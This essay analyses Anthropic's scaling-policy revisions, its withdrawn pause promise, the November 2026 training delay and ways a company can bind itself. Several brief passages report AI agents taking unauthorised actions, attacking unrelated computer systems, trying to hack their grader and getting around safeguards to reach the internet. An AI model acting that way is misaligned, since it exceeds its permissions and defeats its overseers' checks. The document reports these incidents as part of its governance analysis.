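A developer can take other models into account without letting its standard drift if it fixes the date of comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold depends on what a team could do with the model that it could not otherwise do, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Later releases by Anthropic or anyone else do not change that baseline. A developer can also report both absolute and marginal risk. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models for covering both.

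### Tests that cannot settle the question

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

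Despite this doubt, Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required, without deciding that Opus 4.6 had reached it. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 when it announced the model. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful result when the required response is a report, but it would be harder to carry out most of a pause.

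Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating. By August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further gains.

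By then Anthropic was using a different threshold, which a developer reaches when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The public August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

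Alongside that review, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With a range that wide, a developer can continue if it waits for proof that it has crossed the threshold, but must act if it is required to rule that out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same study and thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed.

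In the end, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Counting expected doublings is a good defence against slow evidence, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

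### Definitions that change as models approach

Anthropic reworded this threshold several times. Version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, introduced a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1, in March 2025, split it into AI R&D-4 and a higher level for models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, described that acceleration as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It took effect two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6. The current policy's threshold for automated research no longer mentions entry-level work, but the policy still covers part of the concern behind AI R&D-4 through a separate threshold for AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage.

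In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy specified that "doubling the rate of progress" means AI capabilities improve twice as fast. The phrase could also have meant that researchers get twice as much done, which is easier to satisfy. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Twice that pace would be an 81-fold gain, the equivalent of two normal years in one. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, and this doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grew as before, the gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal pace. This would have met the threshold only under the reading Anthropic rejected.

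Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, narrowed the definition again. Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays flat because something else, such as the supply of chips, slows it down. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI speeds up the building of better AI and the pace keeps rising, and a flat trend might stay flat. The reasoning is coherent, but the change came one week before the date by which METR thought a crossing plausible.

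Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3 of its RSP, in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the earlier wording as focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording probably sets a higher bar, because a model could really help a team long before it could replace the specialist the team lacks.

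Google DeepMind made a similar change. In the second version of its framework, the threshold for automated AI research included models "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The third version refers only to "historical rates", without a number or dates. "Historical" could eventually include years in which AI had already sped up the work, which would make the same acceleration look smaller. Stelling and colleagues also found that the company had merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one less precise threshold, and had given no clear justification for such changes.

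### Safeguards that shrink

A developer can also keep a threshold but weaken the safeguards it requires once a model reaches it. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders, as well as anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

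Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one by bypassing its refusals than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, the worry was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on theft. Outsiders can assess this argument about where the danger lies, but it would have been more persuasive some months earlier, when the company did not yet need to meet the standard.

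xAI loosened its promises through small wording changes. In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said in its framework only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications, and it had changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it may do so.

The required response matters most for the threshold that Anthropic declared it had met in November. The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, at this threshold, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, including ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security that would probably stop even well-resourced attackers and protection against malicious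 insiders with the highest level of access, but writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own. Version 3.0 had also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Declaring the threshold met therefore obliged Anthropic to do a good deal less than a comparable declaration would have under the earlier policy.

### Telling correction from erosion

None of this proves bad faith. People wrote the first thresholds before the models existed, and some were bound to be wrong. In 2023 Anthropic treated an early ability of models to copy themselves and survive on their own as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had specified did not require them, and kept it as a reason for further testing. Keeping the old rule would have directed effort at a lesser danger. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic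 had always been free to revise its policy, although people could easily get the impression that it was giving up that freedom.

The timing of a change is some evidence of which kind it is. Revising a threshold while models are still far from it brings the developer no immediate benefit, so the developer has little reason to do it except that the revision is right. The 2025 security change and the July 2026 redefinition both came when the developer had something to gain. But people often discover what is wrong with a definition only when they first have to apply it, so a late change is suspicious but not conclusive.

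Versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 each made a threshold harder to reach or a safeguard easier to meet, at least on the most natural reading. Version 2.1 tightened the rules in one respect by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Honest corrections should tighten rules as well as loosen them over time, unless the original rules were deliberately cautious, in which case learning more would mostly justify loosening them. Five changes are too few to show whether these were honest corrections to cautious rules or a gradual weakening of the commitment.

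A revision also deserves more trust if someone without a stake in the next release had to approve it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, but neither the trust nor any outsider can block a change to the policy itself.

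Anthropic explains its changes better than most developers. Anyone can reconstruct the history above from its changelog, whereas Stelling and colleagues had to compare the texts of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. But Anthropic's policy lets it publish a revision on the day it takes effect, and Anthropic (2026) explained version 3.0 on the day it came into force. Critics can then object only after the decision has been made. If a developer published the proposed wording and its reasons a few months ahead, outsiders could judge the argument before anyone knew which model would benefit. The developer could also report whether its current models cross the threshold under both the old and the new definition. If they are clearly below both, the change has not exempted any current model.

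The November declaration counts in Anthropic's favour. A company determined never to reach its threshold could have redefined it again, but Anthropic declared the threshold met under the narrowest definition it had written. However, it had less to lose by then, because crossing a threshold could no longer oblige it to pause.

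## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before ever having to pause under it. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model, although no rule required it to. This is the best-documented case of a pause promise approaching its trigger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, explained his reasons at length, and people who had taken the promise seriously answered him in public.

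### The 2023 promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In it, Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new ..." whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety procedures. When it announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in such cases. Anthropic hoped this would give it a commercial incentive to work on safety, because it could resume scaling only by finishing the safeguards.

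Models in 2023 were at ASL-2. Anthropic described ASL-3 in some detail but left most of ASL-4 and everything above it for later. It had therefore promised to wait for safeguards it had not yet specified, and nobody could say whether the wait would last weeks or years.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Karnofsky, it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon was low. It had not established that the model could give such help. Nine months later, after much further work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

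The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for help with such weapons and are hard to trick. Getting them to work took many teams. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade partners that sell access to Claude to run the same checks. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have got this far without the policy or something very similar, but he is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort.

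Karnofsky is less satisfied with the security work. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, to make the weights harder to steal. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

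The promise changed what Anthropic built. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company did not have to pause, but the next level was going to be much harder.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the commitment to pause unilaterally when safeguards fell short, along with the requirement to have a fixed set of safeguards in place at each new level. An appendix still provides for delay in some circumstances, depending partly on how close competitors are. Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, a move towards outside review of those reports, and a list of the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

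One goal from the roadmap illustrates the difference. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its classifiers, and had "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated system, compared the system's results with the outsiders' between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. The work is useful, but missing the deadline would only have embarrassed Anthropic, whereas under the old policy a lack of safeguards could have stopped it from training. Anthropic can also change its goals, but it keeps the old versions in a public archive.

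The risk reports replace a verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold with an argument about how dangerous it is. On misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit much of the remaining damage. The report also lists ways this argument could fail. For example, abilities might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Critics can challenge each claim, which is harder to do with a bare statement that a model is below its threshold, but no fixed response follows if a claim turns out to be wrong.

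### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had worked full-time at Anthropic, mainly on its policy, since January 2025. He had pushed for the rewrite for about a year and accepted significant responsibility for it.

Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. As the old policy was usually understood, the company would by then have had to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do so in time. Anthropic could pause development, potentially for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. The requirement had also stopped motivating staff. ASL-3 had been hard but achievable, while ASL-4 was so daunting and abstract that they could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

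He did not think Anthropic should pause alone for that long. Doing so might be right if the rest of the industry behaved similarly, but he found that implausible. In his view, the policies were meant to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to create agreement about the risks, but never to get careful developers to slow down while others carried on. Those aims do not need an unbreakable promise, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own public standard.

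Karnofsky doubted that a company could shock governments into acting by halting its main business. His reason was what he called the "grey zone", the period when a company can no longer show that its model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that zone over biological weapons since May 2025. Karnofsky had once imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win political support for a halt. He now expected years of ambiguous evidence, during which a company that paused would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

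He also reported that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Staff felt pressure not to declare that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, because they knew what would follow. This evidence is important because it comes from inside the company, but it supports two opposite remedies. Anthropic removed the consequence, and nine months later it declared that a threshold had been met. It could instead have kept the consequence and given the judgement to someone with no stake in the answer.

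Karnofsky thinks safety policies should achieve the most risk reduction for each unit of harm to the business. He wants to limit that harm because he expects demands that look unreasonable to produce a backlash and to tempt people into satisfying the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, not because he values the business for its own sake. He leaves open that a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to sound the alarm, but denies that Anthropic should commit to one in advance.

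### The critics' reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast. He had been asking them about what he considered an earlier broken promise not to advance the state of the art. They replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose account he had found consistent over the years.

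Karnofsky could point to his 2024 paper, which suggested that companies reserve the right to stop complying if a rival without similar limits came close to overtaking them. Habryka answered that the employees he spoke to had never described Anthropic's promise that way. A promise to pause only if others do is much weaker than an unconditional one, and Anthropic could have written the weaker promise from the start.

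Habryka also denied that the original policy had made clear when Anthropic would pause. It contained conditions, but the company's leaders could rewrite them, so he thought a pause depended on whether those leaders considered it a good idea. In his view, you haven't committed to anything if you can change the commitment at any time, and Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency.

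This objection is strong but slightly overstated. Laws and contracts bind people even though legislatures can amend laws and the parties to a contract can agree to change it. How much a promise binds depends on who must agree to change it and what they would lose by doing so. Anthropic's leaders needed no outsider's consent, so the only deterrent was damage to the company's reputation. The anger in February showed that this damage was real, but it was not large enough to stop them.

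Other critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the link between danger and pausing. One wrote that people had made career decisions because of that link. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen. Another objected that he treated weak political support as a fact Anthropic had to adapt to, when the company could have helped create that support by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Some pointed out that Amodei and Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, would both become very rich when Anthropic went public.

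GovAI's analysis is less heated, but it also describes a large change, from safeguards Anthropic had to have in place before continuing development to safeguards it would like the whole industry to have.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that Anthropic does more good by staying at the front. Amodei's theory is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading company's good practices because they want the same recruits and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also draws rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that the practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company can influence rivals this way to some extent from second place. If so, losing the lead through a pause would damage Anthropic's mission less than Karnofsky's argument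 suggests, although a pause of several years would probably leave the company well behind second place.

### What kind of reversal it was

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, before anyone had judged that a model had reached the next level. Withdrawing a promise shortly before it is likely to fall due has much the same effect as calling off a pause, so it raises the same question of whether the decision reflected new information, a change in preferences or personnel, or time inconsistency.

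Karnofsky's account suggests that new information led to the change. He described it as learning from design flaws. Anthropic had learned how hard it is to protect model weights from states, and how long the evidence about a danger can stay inconclusive. He wrote that the change did not come from a belief that current models were very dangerous, or from a sudden realisation that regulation wasn't coming. In the worked example above, a promise to pause is worth making only if the developer would lose less than 7 by pausing. Anthropic's founders may have expected a pause of a few months, with a loss of 5, and then discovered that it might last for years, with a loss of 15. If so, they would not have made the promise had they known, and reversing it would be a reasonable response to news. However, Anthropic had not specified ASL-4 in 2023, so outsiders have no original estimate to compare with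 the later one.

METR's 2023 outline had already discussed the danger that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time. Because these problems were not new, this part of the case looks more like time inconsistency than a response to new information. By 2026 Anthropic had already received much of whatever benefit the promise brought, and what remained was the sacrifice of keeping it. One possible benefit was recruitment. Amodei later wrote, in the second of his essays on pacing, that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He did not name the pause commitment as one of those practices, so its share of the credit is unknown.

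A change of personnel explains less. Karnofsky joined after the company made the promise, but Amodei was chief executive throughout, and even Habryka thought Karnofsky's views had stayed the same.

New information therefore explains well why Anthropic gave up the particular safeguards it had planned for the next level, but it explains less well why the company removed the pause. Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly this situation, when models got ahead of safeguards, and it could have rewritten the safeguards and kept the promise to wait for them. The three-way test assumes a planner who once meant to pause, so it does not cover the possibility that the people behind the promise never agreed on what it meant. Some employees apparently thought they had made a binding commitment, while Karnofsky saw a useful way to put pressure on the company. If the leaders shared his view all along,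 they changed the text to match their intentions, and outsiders had been relying on a promise that the leaders never intended to keep as written.

### The turn towards pacing

Anthropic did stop some training a few months later, because of two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported at the start of September that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Another leading AI company had already disclosed a similar pause.

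Later that month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

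He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's October filing to sell shares that Anthropic would not pace itself beyond that step. He also noted that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

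In November Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met, and on the 19th its shares began trading. The sale raised $81 billion, the largest such offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later Amodei published the second essay. In it he asked Congress for a law built on five principles:

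- risk assessments each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally
- mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI, in the form of a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to build the next one
- a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole

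He suggested two options for the last of these, either capping the computing power that companies use for AI research or blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he is more enthusiastic about the second option, because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Anthropic reasoned the same way in 2023, and the proposal is a conditional pause plan much like the one the company had given up, except that the government would enforce it on everyone. Amodei's position is coherent if his objection to the old promise was that it bound Anthropic alone.

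### Training or release

Amodei also announced a delay, and journalists disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with a pause in releases. Johnson described a six-week delay in releasing the latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, referred to the model's release in the headline but to training in the text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

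*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of the essay in which Amodei wrote that pretraining of the next model, planned for November, would wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. The six weeks therefore apply to training. Elsewhere in the essay, he described a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models and a limit on Anthropic's own use of one of them. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also distinguishes the training delay from the release pause. The waiting period that Anthropic is trying out is a fourth measure.

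| What Anthropic held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | At least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied by January |
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers against misuse were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Amodei gave no length |
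| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | A first step towards a speed limit | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic's pause in the summer and OpenAI's in September did follow such incidents. According to Lotz, OpenAI paused after an internal model got around safeguards to reach the internet.

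### How large the delay was

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The two assessments are compatible because six weeks can be a large part of a company's lead and still make little difference to when the technology becomes dangerous.

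By the same model, the 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. Even if nothing happened during each wait, that would gain 84 days. He adds that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but won't adopt them alone.

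Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public pretence. Outsiders cannot verify the delay from the announcement, but other steps that Amodei described would be harder to fake. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the capabilities work, are following.

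Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Nolan reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that a company can announce a short pause soon after going public without its share price falling, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating over the weekend.

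### A pause without a rule

The November delay shows that a developer with full discretion may still stop something valuable before an accident forces it to. It also shows that Mowshowitz's October reading of the share filing was too pessimistic. The delay resembles in form what Anthropic promised in 2023. The company decided that its next model needed better security and alignment than it had at the time, and delayed training.

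As in the worked example, a developer will pause without a promise if it loses little enough by doing so. A six-week delay, with other research continuing and $81 billion newly raised, may well have met that condition. The dispute in February was about a pause that might last for years while rivals continued their work, and the delay is little evidence of what Anthropic would do in that case. Amodei said it would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, which is a much more demanding condition than safeguards being missing.

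A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended that stance with a rough calculation. If a developer believes things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology first, but only 60% if anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but the commenter offered them only as an illustration, and any developer could come up with similar numbers for itself. The calculation also leaves out any chance that the others would slow down in response.

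A developer that pauses at its own discretion also loses the benefits of others believing in advance that it will pause. Anthropic announced the delay only after it had begun, so rivals could not have considered it when planning for the autumn, and no recruit could have joined because of it. Outsiders cannot predict the next delay either. Anthropic chose the standard for resuming when it chose to stop, has given no measure of that standard beyond being "satisfied" with its progress, and will judge for itself in January whether it has met the standard.

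Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise these steps over time. Anthropic updated the web page for its scaling policy on 2 December, but the newest version listed there is still 3.4, which took effect in July. The company can therefore end the delay, extend it or never repeat it without changing its policy.

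## Ways a company can bind itself

Anthropic did not need a commitment device for its November delay because its leaders wanted to stop. A device matters when leaders would rather continue after the condition for a pause is met. It can make continuing worse for them or remove part of the decision from their control. Its strength depends largely on who can undo it.

### Public promises and dated goals

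The easiest device to adopt is a public promise. Leaders who call off a promised pause lose some trust among staff, customers and regulators. But if they can see the trigger coming, they can withdraw the promise early, when the embarrassment is smaller. Karnofsky gave a similar reason for rewriting Anthropic's policy when he did. He thought that dropping the commitment at the last moment would send rivals a much worse signal than a reasoned revision beforehand. He may be right about the signal, but withdrawing early also lets a company avoid much of the loss of trust that was supposed to make it keep its promise.

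The penalty for breaking a promise is also small if the public never thought much of the promise. Karnofsky expected general audiences to find a one-sided pause commitment unreasonable once they understood it. A vague promise is even easier to abandon. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 share prospectus, but as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out, the words had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning them.

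A public goal can still change what a company does before a pause is triggered. Karnofsky's evidence is Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thinks the policy influenced staff mostly because everyone in the company knew its leaders had publicly declared the goal. Anyone whose plans endangered it met resistance and might have to argue the case with senior staff. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, colleagues often reminded people who wanted to change them that the next update would have to explain why. In his view, staff might have sacrificed everything else to the goal if they had feared a halt, but they never did.

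This judgement comes from an insider who wanted to remove the pause commitment, and the commitment was formally in force while the teams did the work. The safety roadmap that replaced it in February 2026 is a cleaner test, because Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a goal. The company shares the roadmap with all full-time staff and publishes a redacted version. Under its policy, Anthropic must discuss missed goals in its risk reports, and it promises to "strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it cannot meet them.

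By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In October, it met its goal for automated jailbreak testing ahead of the deadline. That is a respectable start, although launching a research project is much easier than making it succeed, and Anthropic chose goals it expected to reach. Karnofsky defends this choice by comparing the company to a runner, who will go faster trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

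Goals of this kind can shorten a pause by getting safeguards finished sooner, but they do not oblige a developer to wait if it reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

### A safety officer more cautious than the company

A government tempted to create surprise inflation can hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The economist Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 why this helps and what society loses by it.

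In a simplified version of his model, the government wants employment to be *k* above its natural level. Random shocks, *z*, also hit the economy after people have agreed their wages, and the central banker can respond to them. Let *c* be the weight the banker gives to avoiding inflation, relative to meeting the employment target. Inflation is then

π = k/c + z/(1 + c).

The first term is the inflation people expect because they know the banker is tempted to inflate. It does nothing for employment, and a stricter banker, with a higher *c*, reduces it. The second term is the banker's response to shocks, which protects employment. A stricter banker reduces that too, so a larger share of each shock, c/(1 + c), falls on employment.

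Suppose the public's weight on inflation is 1, *k* is 1 and the shocks have a variance of 1. Leaving out a part that no banker can change, the expected loss to the public is 1.5 if the banker shares its values, about 0.74 if the banker's weight is 3, and 1 if the banker cares only about inflation. A little extra strictness lowers expected inflation straight away and does little harm, because the banker's response to shocks stays close to the best one. A banker who is too strict responds too little to shocks. Rogoff therefore concluded that the government should appoint someone stricter than itself, but not someone who ignores employment.

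A developer could likewise give the pause decision to an officer who worries more about harm than the company does. In the 3-5-4 example, an officer who valued the harm at 6 would pause, and outsiders who knew this could believe the promise. The officer would also sometimes pause when new evidence had made the danger look small, or when stopping had become unusually damaging. But if the company undervalues harm to the public, an officer who seems overcautious to its board may be weighing the harm correctly.

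Delegating the decision to pause to an officer works only if the company cannot overrule or replace that officer when the trigger is met. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. But the policy does not require the officer to be more cautious than anyone else, and it does not protect the officer from dismissal. The chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

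### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can also give power to people with no financial stake in its success, as Anthropic did with its five-seat Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped draft the arrangement. They can now elect four of the seven directors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was appointed as a trustee in June 2026.

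Version 3.2 of the scaling policy gave the Trust regular briefings and a say over outside reviews of the risk reports. A review can cover all or part of a report, and Anthropic can keep the review private. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic may withhold material from them only for legal reasons. The trustees can therefore check what management tells them, but these rights do not let them stop a model.

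Another clause comes closer to binding Anthropic. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This checks an argument that can weaken a threshold over time. But the policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays "a major role", and the board can delete the clause after consulting the Trust, even without its consent.

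In other cases, trustees who wanted a pause would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That takes time, and it depends on the Trust having filled its board seats. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

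The terms on which Anthropic went public limit the Trust further. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the Trust's single share lets it elect and remove its own directors but gives it no vote on general shareholder matters. The seven founders jointly control another share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the other directors. The Trust's share has no end date. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

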